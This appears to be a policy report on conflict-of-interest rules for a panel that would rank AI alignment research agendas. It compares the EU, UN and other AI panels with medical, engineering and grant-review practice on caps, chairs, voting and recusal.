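Suppose the illustrative panel of 18 votes on whether an agenda should be a top priority, six members have ties to developers, and the other 12 are evenly split. If ties had the average effect in Nejstgaard and colleagues' pooled data on individual votes, each of the six would have a 57 per cent chance of voting yes, and the ties would add about 0.4 of a vote to the expected yes total. If the ties had the same effect as membership of a single drug company's advisory board, they would add about two votes, enough to turn a defeat by 10 votes to eight into a win by 10 to eight.

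The larger estimate is probably the better warning for developers' staff, but neither describes them well. The FDA studies mostly concern outside experts with consulting fees, grants or modest investments, and the industry's own representatives on FDA committees do not vote. In Lurie and colleagues' data, only 19 per cent of members' consulting conflicts were worth more than $10,000, whereas the average Anthropic employee has tens of millions of dollars in equity. Krimsky told The Chronicle of Higher Education that studies funded by companies tend to favour them whatever the size of the financial relationship. If that is true of panels too, an engineer with millions in shares may be no more biased than a professor with a small fee, but nobody has tested this over anything like the range of wealth found in AI.

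On the other hand, an FDA committee often votes on a single product, and approval can be worth a lot of money to its maker. A panel that ranks interpretability above alignment theory gives no company a comparable financial gain. Financial bias should therefore be weaker on most agendas, although a member who works for a developer may still favour the methods she uses every day.

Pham-Kanter's finding about people with ties to several companies applies least well to AI. A doctor paid by two rival drug makers has interests that partly cancel out, because approval of one company's drug can hurt the other. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for customers, but both could gain from public money for research their products need and lose from research that leads to costly safeguards. A researcher with grants from both might therefore be no more neutral about such research than someone with a grant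 from one.

The evidence also differs. FDA committees judge a drug from trials that its maker had to run, and members can debate the same data. An alignment panel has to guess which research will matter for systems that nobody has built yet. That leaves more room for prior beliefs, as in the opinion pieces that Nejstgaard and colleagues examined, and makes honest disagreement harder to distinguish from bias.

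## What membership rules have AI panels adopted so far?

The European Union bars AI providers' employees from its scientific panel on AI. The United Nations admits company staff to its panel but allows no more than two members from the same organisation. Other AI bodies leave more to the judgment of whoever picks the members.

The table compares six AI panels. Members count as company staff if the panel's own list gives them a current post at a for-profit company, even if they also teach at a university. Past jobs, shares and research grants do not count, so the figures understate members' ties to industry.

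| Body | Who chooses the members | May company staff take part? | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Not if they work for an AI provider | 60 members, mostly academics |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Yes, up to two per organisation | 8 of 40 are company staff |
| International AI Safety Report (writers) | The chair | No rule against it | 33 writers besides the chair, none at a frontier developer |
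| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Conference organisers | Yes | Over 100 participants, some from frontier developers |
| Alignment Project advisory board | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Includes a member of OpenAI's board |
| US AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes | 13 of the first 22 members were company executives |

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks, and on how to manage those risks. The British government announced it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and made Yoshua Bengio its chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first report. Under these procedures, Bengio chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. Reports should also be transparent about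 "the interests of those contributing", but the procedures include no disclosure form, financial threshold or instructions for handling a conflict.

Governments choose the members of the separate advisory panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) lists members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including Canada's chief science adviser and a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo. The procedures do not bar governments from nominating company employees. However, the panel only advises Bengio, and members who still disagree with him can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

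The second report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 33 writers besides Bengio. Most work at universities, think tanks or non-profits, and none gives a frontier developer as an affiliation, although no written rule excluded developers' employees. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among 18 companies that reviewed a draft. Companies could point out mistakes about their own models, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

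The affiliations do not reveal every tie. One writer, Charlotte Stix, worked for Apollo Research, which tests frontier developers' models. Another, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, had spent a sabbatical at Anthropic. The report also thanks many informal reviewers without giving their employers. These reviewers include Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. A minister might not recognise these names, though most specialists would.

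### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence does similar work with a wider scope. It publishes an annual review of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which should inform policy without prescribing it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for the 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The resolution excludes UN employees from membership but does not exclude employees of any other organization.

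The limits on shared nationality and affiliation changed during the negotiations. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and did not mention affiliation. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) allowed no more than two members with the same affiliation and did not mention nationality. The final resolution limits both but does not define "affiliation", so it is unclear whether two researchers from different Alphabet companies would count as having the same one.

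The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* repeated the limit and stated that the post was unpaid. That probably favours people whose employers will keep paying them while they serve, including those at large companies. More than 2,600 people applied. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates before the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

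The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* identify eight company staff. Five work for large companies:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI and healthcare research at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.
- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank.

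The other three help run smaller firms: Awa Bousso Dramé at CoastGIS, Román Orús at Multiverse Computing and Tuka Alhanai at Ghamut. Alhanai also leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. Four more members founded companies, according to their biographies, which don't list a current post there. Counting them would raise the total from eight to 12. One of the four is the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news company Rappler.

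No company has more than one member, while Princeton and ETH Zurich have two each. The limit per institution has therefore mattered more for universities so far, and it does not restrict the total number of company staff. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Nickel leads alignment research at Meta, so an alignment panel might want his expertise and also worry about his conflict of interest.

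### Disclosure at the UN

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep them up to date after appointment. This is broader than the National Academies' test, because the interest need not be financial. But the resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures, whether the public can see them or what happens if someone has a conflict.

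The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes such gaps to politics. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its procedures. By contrast, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change decide its conflict-of-interest policy together.

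The United Nations' *FAQ* presents disclosure and service in a personal capacity as safeguards of the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that outsiders cannot judge that independence, because the panel's first report did not include members' individual declarations of interests. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish each member's declaration and set up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules for recusal. Dignum was not hostile to the idea of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

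Tucker and colleagues also object, separately from any concern about company money, that the panel never explained how it selected and ranked its topics. The report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues do not question those members' integrity, but argue that without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the choice of members. The same objection would be more damaging to an alignment panel, whose main product would be a ranking.

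The dispute continued in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A limit on how many members can come from the same organisation would not catch ties through funders.

### The EU scientific panel

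The EU created its panel to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Throughout their two-year terms, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This wording leaves room for ordinary contracts, such as a paid chatbot subscription.

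Applicants had to meet the same test when they applied and fill in a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The form closes several gaps in the National Academies' version. It covers support that the applicant's research organisation received in the past five years, as well as support for the applicant personally. It also covers non-monetary support, which would probably include free access to a model, and does not exempt grants awarded on merit.

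The family rule is also broader. Applicants must declare any interest of a spouse, parent or child that others could see as undermining the applicant's independence, so an adult daughter's job at OpenAI would count. Applicants must also report any investment of more than €10,000 in a single relevant company.

Officials decide whether an applicant's declared interest amounts to a conflict, and can then reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations but takes steps to stop search engines from listing them.

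The outright ban covers only employment and contracts, which leaves a gap for shares. A former Anthropic engineer with several million dollars in shares would have to declare them, and officials would then decide whether she could serve. The ban also doesn't cover past jobs, and the members include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI.

The regulation is also unclear about evaluators. Stix is a member, as is Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. If a developer pays an evaluator to test its models, the contract is with the organisation, but the regulation refers to contracts with the expert. The published declarations at least let outsiders ask about such contracts.

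The European Commission announced the panel's 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. According to the Commission, most members are academics, and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The members have nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, for chair. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on AI systems that help to build their successors. Developers' staff would have known more than anyone about those incidents, but their employers also had the most to lose from the discussion.

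Nationality also restricted the Commission's choice. At least 48 members had to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 do. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, objected in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that small countries might not have a suitable specialist. Zenner preferred to choose the best experts regardless of nationality.

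### Whether to exclude or manage conflicts

Zenner also thought some industry ties were acceptable. He argued that many of the best researchers have company grants or contracts to test models, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have no ties and the panel is impartial as a group. His view resembles the National Academies' idea of balance, although the academies would still treat some of those contracts as individual conflicts.

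The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had argued for a stricter approach a year earlier. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest because AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks. It warned that companies could challenge enforcement decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the EU's separate Advisory Forum.

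The Commission's rules fall between these positions, excluding providers' current staff and contractors but letting officials judge grants, shares and past jobs case by case. Industry has seats on the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). ICCL's legal argument is much weaker for an alignment panel, because a company would have no fine or enforcement order to challenge. The forum is easier to copy, since organisers could let developers submit evidence and comments through a separate group that has no vote on the ranking.

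### Exercises that set research priorities

The work on the Singapore Consensus is closer to what an alignment panel would do. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took part alongside academics and government researchers, but all eight planning committee members held university posts. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it after participants commented.

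The resulting document groups research problems under three headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It does not rank the problems or divide a budget among them. An interpretability researcher could therefore argue for including interpretability without lowering the priority of anyone else's work. This made it easier to include company staff and probably to reach a consensus.

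The Alignment Project distributes money, some of it from OpenAI, and its advisory board has included Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director. He is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so a count based on university affiliations would miss his tie to OpenAI.

Under the National Academies' rules, Kolter's OpenAI directorship would be a conflict if the project's work could directly and predictably affect OpenAI's finances. Such an effect seems doubtful while OpenAI is giving money and academics are receiving most of it. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the project's board ranked research agendas, because an OpenAI director would then be helping to set priorities for research that OpenAI helps fund.

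### Boards led by company executives

The US Department of Homeland Security created its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and transport. Thirteen of the first 22 members were company executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet. The others came from government, universities and civil society, including several civil rights groups.

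Critics objected that the government was asking companies that sell AI for advice on its dangers. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, replied that he wanted practical advice from people who develop and use the technology. This defence is reasonable for members such as the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, who would have had to put the advice into practice. It is less convincing for the AI companies, which could have supplied technical information without holding seats.

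In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for what when infrastructure operators use AI. In January 2025 the Trump administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board had lasted about nine months, which was too short to show whether its advice favoured the companies.

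The UN has since convened a similar group, the AI for Good Global Commission, alongside its scientific panel. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff would co-chair the commission with Rwandan President Paul Kagame, and that other members included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the heads of Amazon and Nvidia. An expert from a frontier developer can therefore have a formal role at the UN without joining the scientific panel.

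### Why the rules differ

The EU panel has the most power over companies and the strictest membership rules. A simple majority of the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A member leading one of its tasks can also, with the support of a third of the panel, ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. If OpenAI's employees could join, they might help investigate Anthropic and read its trade secrets. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have no such powers and do not recommend policies, so a company would gain less from having an employee involved in either.

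Even bodies with similar tasks can differ in membership. The latest safety report and the UN panel both review scientific evidence, but the report has no writers from frontier developers, while the panel includes a Google DeepMind employee. The way each body chooses its members probably explains much of this difference. Bengio could pick his own writers, whereas the UN had to balance nationality, gender and expertise in a list that the General Assembly would accept.

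An alignment panel's ranking could direct money to a company, although the panel could not investigate one. The panel would therefore need stricter rules than the Singapore Consensus, which could include one topic without excluding another. The case for a ban as broad as the EU's would be much weaker if companies could not apply for the money.

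## Should seats for developers' staff be capped?

A cap on developers' employees is probably worthwhile if it covers all developers together. A limit per company is too weak on its own, because a few companies could still fill most of the seats. A cap on everyone with a tie to a developer would be stricter, but the field may have too few people without ties to fill the other seats.

### Three kinds of cap

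A company cap limits how many employees of any one developer can serve, much like the UN panel's limit of two members per affiliation. A staff cap limits the total number of employees from all developers. A tie cap also covers shareholders, researchers with grants from developers, evaluators with developer contracts, and close relatives of developers' staff.

Each cap needs definitions for borderline cases, and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has written some for its authors. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) treats a part-time job like a full-time one. It also counts anyone who worked for a relevant company in the 36 months before the review was registered. Researchers must declare payments of any size, but a company's payment to a researcher's university counts as a conflict only if the researcher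 controls the money or has access to it.

Under the same definitions, a professor who works at Google DeepMind one day a week and an engineer who left OpenAI two years ago would each take up a staff seat on an alignment panel. A professor whose laboratory runs on an Anthropic grant would count only towards a tie cap, and a colleague of hers who can't spend any of that money would not count at all. A company cap also needs a rule on corporate groups such as Alphabet. The UN's limit has no such rule.

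### How many seats each cap leaves

Suppose five developers want places on the illustrative panel of 18. A cap of two seats per company would let them fill ten seats, a majority. A cap of one would limit them to five, or 28 per cent. But if four of the other members were academics with grants from developers, people with ties to developers would still hold nine seats, or half.

If the panel averages its members' ratings, five employees who each rate an agenda a point higher raise its average by 0.28, and ten raise it by 0.56. A cap of two seats per company would therefore still let developers' staff reorder agendas that the other members had rated quite differently.

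Capping seats for people with ties to developers would prevent this but could make the panel hard to fill. Suppose 30 people are qualified to serve and only ten have no ties. A one-third cap reserves two-thirds of the seats for people without ties, so the panel can have at most 15 members (ten divided by two-thirds). The table applies the same calculation to other caps, again with illustrative numbers.

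| Most seats that people with ties may hold | People without ties needed for 18 seats | Largest panel if only ten have no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9 | 20 |
| Less than half | 10 | 19 |
| One-third | 12 | 15 |
| One-quarter | 14 | 13 |

These figures assume that all ten agree to serve. If two were too busy, a one-third cap would limit the panel to 12. The organisers would also have to accept everyone available without ties, even if four were theorists and none had worked on AI control. Even the panel of 15 would leave out 15 of the 20 qualified people with ties.

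A staff cap is much less restrictive. Suppose ten of those 20 people are developers' employees and the other ten have grants, contracts or old shares. A one-third staff cap would allow six employees, and the organisers could choose the other 12 members from 20 non-employees. A random draw from the field would produce three to seven employees on average, so the cap would often make no difference. It would matter most when organisers wanted recent experience with the largest models and began with a list of company researchers.

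### Limits in medicine and engineering

The best-known numerical limit comes from the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academies, although the academies set no such limit for their own committees. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) recommends that people with conflicts make up no more than a minority of a panel that writes treatment guidelines. This limit is for panels that cannot do their work without such people. Whenever possible, the report recommends that no member have a conflict and that experts with conflicts advise the panel or review its drafts without joining it.

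The main American cardiology societies were more permissive. Under their 2008 policy, half of a guideline committee could have industry ties, but those members could not vote on recommendations related to those ties. The Institute of Medicine describes this as an attempt to balance conflicts without removing them.

Cochrane is stricter. It used to require that more than half of a review's authors have no conflict, and its 2020 policy raised the share to two-thirds, as a Cochrane working paper had proposed. Cochrane bars employees of companies with a financial interest in the topic altogether, and the remaining third is for people with lesser ties such as consulting fees, research grants and shares, so the policy is not a precedent for giving a third of an alignment panel's seats to developers' staff. A panel should state its cap as a number of seats, because fractions and rounded percentages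 can give different results. Macbeth and colleagues write Cochrane's minimum as "at least 67% (two-thirds)", but on an 18-seat panel two-thirds is 12, while 67 per cent is slightly more than 12 and would require 13.

Engineering is a closer parallel, because committees that write technical standards usually include rival manufacturers. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits such committees, has a traditional test of balance: no single interest category should have more than a third of the members on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard (ANSI, 2025). Manufacturers of a product could form one category and its users another. The rules require a test of whether one group dominated the process only if an interested party complains in writing.

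None of these bodies based its fraction on evidence about how panels behave. The medical data are too sparse to show whether the proportion of conflicted members matters. A third is a reasonable convention, and an alignment panel could justify a cap of five or seven seats almost as easily as six.

### Compliance and side effects

Organisations don't always adopt the limits that experts recommend. Brems, Davis and Clayton report in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* that few guideline organisations met the Institute of Medicine's conflict-of-interest requirements when it issued them in 2011. A funder that wants a cap should therefore put it in the contract with whoever runs the panel.

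In 2007, the US Congress limited the use of advisers with conflicts of interest on the FDA's advisory committees. *Twisted Advice* (Stade, 2009), a report for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, explains that the act required the agency to cut the number of advisers serving under conflict-of-interest waivers by a quarter, to about 18 per cent of all advisers by 2012. Cooper and Golec found that expertise dropped after the act, which suggests that a cap could also reduce expertise on an alignment panel, although drug committees need a much wider range of specialists.

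Officials can also meet a cap in name only, by reclassifying members. Stade found that several government committees responded to criticism by keeping the same members and changing their designation from "representative" of an interest group to independent adviser. On the board that advises on American organic food standards, the government gave the consumer seat to Katrina Heinze, who worked for the food company General Mills. She resigned after consumer groups objected, and later returned to the board in a seat for scientists. Her successor in the consumer seat was a former General Mills employee. An alignment panel could do something similar by counting a developer's chief scientist as an academic because he also teaches one course a year.

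A rule against one kind of tie can increase another. The US Environmental Protection Agency barred researchers who held its grants from its advisory committees until courts ruled the policy illegal. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the ban, the share of academics on the agency's Science Advisory Board fell from 79 to 47 per cent between 2017 and 2020, while the share of industry members rose from 6 to 22 per cent. The agency's leaders chose the new members, so the ban may not explain the whole change. But a cap on alignment panel members with ties could have a similar effect if it counted government grants or treated an unrestricted grant from a developer like a salary. A professor with such a grant would then fill a capped seat just as a developer's engineer would, and the organisers might choose the engineer for knowing more about current models.

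### The arguments for and against

The best argument for a staff cap is that outsiders can check it. Anyone with the membership list and a search engine can count developers' employees in an afternoon. The National Academies' findings that a conflict is unavoidable cannot be checked this way. A tie cap is also harder to check than a staff cap, because the public cannot see most grants, shares and marriages unless members disclose them. A staff cap also gives organisers a reason to refuse when a sponsor or company presses them to add another developer employee.

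A cap limits the damage if developers' employees share an interest or a blind spot, which the organisers cannot rule out in advance. Critics can object that a cap equates a person's employer with her opinions. It is true that two Anthropic researchers may disagree with each other about interpretability more sharply than either does with a professor at Berkeley, and that the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were not speaking for the company. But the case for a cap does not depend on employees agreeing with one another.

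However, a cap will not prevent blind spots that come from a person's speciality. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 22 studies of how panel members' professions affect their medical judgments. Overall, people who performed a procedure considered it appropriate in more situations than people who did not. In five of the studies, panels from several disciplines were generally more cautious than panels from one. An alignment panel with no developers' employees and ten interpretability professors would probably have the same problem. Organisers also need to check how many members work on each research agenda.

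A more practical objection is that developers and their staff could evade the cap. An engineer could resign a month before the panel meets, or a company could lend her to a university. Cochrane's three-year look-back would catch the first case, and counting part-time and unpaid posts would catch most of the second. Neither rule would catch someone who plans to join a developer after the panel finishes. The look-back would also count people who left a developer in protest and now hold no shares. The organisers could exempt them case by case, but each exemption would make the cap harder for outsiders to check.

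The most serious objection to a cap is that it may exclude the person who knows that a method has failed. If six employees already have seats, a strict cap of six would exclude a seventh who has run the only large trial of a monitoring system. She could still brief the panel and answer written questions later, or she could replace one of the six, since a cap limits only how many insiders serve. The organisers should therefore choose insiders for the gaps they fill in the panel's expertise. If each of five developers expects a seat, the companies will probably choose people they trust to represent them, and all five may be policy managers.

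### The chair

Many bodies that accept some conflicts of interest among members still require a chair without any. The Institute of Medicine says neither a chair nor a co-chair should have a conflict, and the cardiology societies applied the same rule to their chairs while allowing half the committee to have ties. Cochrane requires the first and last authors of a review to have no relevant financial conflicts.

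Nejstgaard and colleagues found no data on conflicted chairs, so the case for this rule rests on what chairs do. A chair typically decides who speaks, when discussion ends and how the report describes disagreements. Yoshua Bengio's powers over the International AI Safety Report show how far the role can extend. An independent chair is also easy to find, because the illustrative pool has ten candidates without ties and the chair need not be the leading expert on any agenda. The organisers could therefore apply the broadest definition of a tie to the chair, including grants and family links, even if they used a narrower one for everyone else.

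The same reasoning applies to whoever drafts the report. The Institute of Medicine describes how the American College of Chest Physicians put methodologists without conflicts in charge of its guidelines on preventing blood clots. Specialists with some conflicts took part, but a methodologist had final responsibility for summarizing the evidence in each chapter and rating its quality. An alignment panel could appoint a drafter without ties to developers for each agenda. A developer's engineer could then explain why a monitoring method had failed, and the drafter would decide how much weight to give the failure.

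### Voting thresholds

The effect of a cap depends on how many votes a decision needs. Suppose six of the 18 members are developers' employees, and the panel votes on whether an agenda should be a top priority, with a simple majority of ten needed to pass. If all six employees vote yes, they need only four of the 12 independent members, so the agenda could pass even if two-thirds of the independent members opposed it.

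Requiring two-thirds of the panel, or 12 votes, would raise the required number of independent supporters to six. But it would also make blocking easier, because six employees voting no would need only one independent opponent to defeat a proposal. At three-quarters, or 14 votes, five employees could block it alone. That could matter for research on hidden capabilities, where a developer's main interest might be to keep the topic off the list.

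A double majority avoids most of this problem. A proposal would need ten votes overall, including at least seven from the 12 members who don't work for developers. The employees could still decide a close vote, but they couldn't pass an agenda that most independent members opposed or block one that ten of them supported. If the panel averages ratings, it could rank the agendas with and without the employees' scores. If two agendas changed order, the panel could discuss them again or publish them as tied.

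Stade would go further and bar any adviser serving under a conflict-of-interest waiver from voting. An alignment panel could bar all developers' staff from voting, and the number of seats they held would then matter less. But staff could still influence the vote through discussion, so the panel would need some limit on their numbers.

The thresholds should also apply to the members present at each meeting. If five independent members miss the final meeting, six employees make up 46 per cent of those present. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes an extreme example. In 1980 a maker of plastic pipes for electrical wiring asked an American fire safety association to approve them in its electrical code. A simple majority of the members at the annual meeting could decide the matter. Steel pipe makers and their allies recruited 230 people to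 join the association and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A panel with 18 appointed members could not be outvoted by new recruits, but it could require a quorum of independent members to guard against absences.

### Competitors in the same room

The steel makers' victory also led to an antitrust case. A jury found that they had unreasonably restrained competition and awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law requires to be tripled. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules, and the jury accepted that they acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the immunity for lobbying the government did not protect the steel makers, because they had taken part in a private body's decision. It added that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment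 and the procedures keep members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

An alignment panel is less exposed because ranking research agendas does not keep anyone's product off the market. The risk would grow if the panel recommended one company's testing platform, or if funders and insurers began to require the methods it favoured. A cap on seats for developers' staff and an independent chair would then help show that competitors had not controlled the outcome.

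A recent lawsuit has made companies more nervous about meeting at all. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, the case centres on a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on a slowdown. The leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

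Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers, which called on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs are therefore using a statement signed by employees as evidence that their employers coordinated. A company lawyer might worry about a panel report signed by staff from five rivals, especially if it recommended delaying some kinds of model until safety research caught up. But these are only allegations, and the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for rules. Advising a funder on which research to support is also very different from agreeing to withhold products.

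Most antitrust experts questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, thought existing law could cope with safety cooperation (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The question was about competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which is much riskier than ranking research. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to address safety concerns within current law.

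A special antitrust exemption looks unlikely soon. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security. Organisers who don't want to wait could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed activity. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this. It would probably be excessive for a panel that only ranks broad agendas, but sensible for one that compares companies' methods.

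The cap also affects the risk of agreements between rivals. If five seats go to developers' staff, a cap of one per company fills them with people from five competitors, whereas five employees of a single developer could not make such an agreement. That is not a good reason to prefer the single-developer panel, because its bias would be much worse. But a panel with staff from several developers needs rules about what they discuss. Release dates, prices, hiring and unannounced products should be off the agenda, and a lawyer or an independent member of staff should keep minutes.

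These rules could conflict with the main reason for inviting insiders, which is to learn about unpublished results. If an OpenAI engineer explains which safeguards failed on an unreleased model, she may also reveal when the company can launch it. The panel's staff could instead interview each company separately and give members a summary without names or dates. That would protect competition better than an open discussion, but members could not question the engineer directly.

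## Can members be recused only from the agendas in which they have a stake?

Recusal by agenda is a weak safeguard when a panel ranks only a few agendas. A member who leaves the room while colleagues score her agenda can still move it up the list by giving the others low scores. Recusal works better when reviewers judge many small proposals, because marking down one rival then does little to help the reviewer's own proposal. An alignment panel can use recusal while it gathers evidence, but people without a large stake in any agenda should decide the final ranking.

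### How other reviewers do it

The National Academies use both partial and full exclusion. Under their 2025 policy for oversight boards, a member with a financial conflict may not take part in the affected matter but stays on the board for everything else. Committees that write recommendations normally exclude such a person altogether, so an alignment panel run by the academies could not simply adopt the boards' rule.

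According to the National Academies' *Frequently Asked Questions* for the planetary science survey that began in 2020, the first author of a white paper promoting a mission could not join the steering group or any panel that might assess that mission. Authors and endorsers of papers on scientific questions could serve. A similar rule for an alignment panel would admit someone who had written about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, but not someone who had proposed a new interpretability centre. The FAQ's answer on eligibility did not mention co-authors on mission papers, who may be just as committed to the project.

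Panels of astronomers that award telescope time recuse members from individual proposals. STScI's *Conflicts of Interest*, the rules of the institute that runs the Hubble telescope's science programme, covers a reviewer's own proposals, those of close collaborators and those that closely compete with the reviewer's own. A reviewer with a conflict does not read, grade or comment on the proposal, and leaves without saying why while the others discuss it.

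The NRAO, which runs American radio telescopes, has similar rules for the panels that first review its proposals. The panel chairs then meet as a final committee to recommend how to allocate telescope time, which is the stage most like an alignment panel's ranking. The rules are looser there because the observatory considers it "impractical" to enforce them rigorously for every kind of conflict. It always excludes members from decisions on their own proposals and on any they feel unable to judge fairly, but it relies partly on committee members to point out other conflicts, such as a recent collaboration.

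American health agencies have a stricter rule for direct competitions. Under Public Health Service regulations, a reviewer with a conflict over a grant application normally steps aside from that application alone. But when several bidders compete for one contract, a conflict over one bid generally bars the reviewer from judging any of them. The agency's director can let the reviewer judge the other bids if the reviewer has essential expertise that no other available reviewer has.

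### A stake table

The organisers of an alignment panel would first need to define each agenda precisely enough for members to know whether their own work falls within it. Staff could then record each member's stakes in each agenda before the first discussion. They could follow the European Medicines Agency (2024), which treats jobs, consulting, shares and patents as direct interests. Its indirect interests include company funding that an institution receives for the expert's work, and the direct interests of the expert's spouse, parent or child.

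An alignment panel could count a stake as direct if the member, her laboratory or her employer might win money for the agenda, or if she owns shares in a company that might. This is broader than the academies' definition of a conflict, because it includes a professor who hopes to apply for a grant. The table shows how this definition might apply to five invented members.

| Member | Interpretability | Evaluations | AI control | Alignment theory | Scalable oversight | Multi-agent safety |
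|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability engineer at a developer | Direct | Direct | Direct | None | Direct | None |
| Interpretability professor | Direct | None | None | None | None | None |
| Evaluator at a non-profit | None | Direct | Indirect | None | None | None |
| Theorist married to a developer's oversight researcher | None | None | None | Direct | Indirect | None |
| Statistician from another field | None | None | None | None | None | None |

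The panel must also decide what each kind of stake bars a member from doing. One workable rule would let a member with a direct stake answer questions about the agenda, then leave before the others discuss and score it. A member with an indirect stake could join the discussion but not score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the European Medicines Agency similarly used to let doctors who led company-sponsored trials discuss the medicine concerned, but excluded them from the final deliberations and vote.

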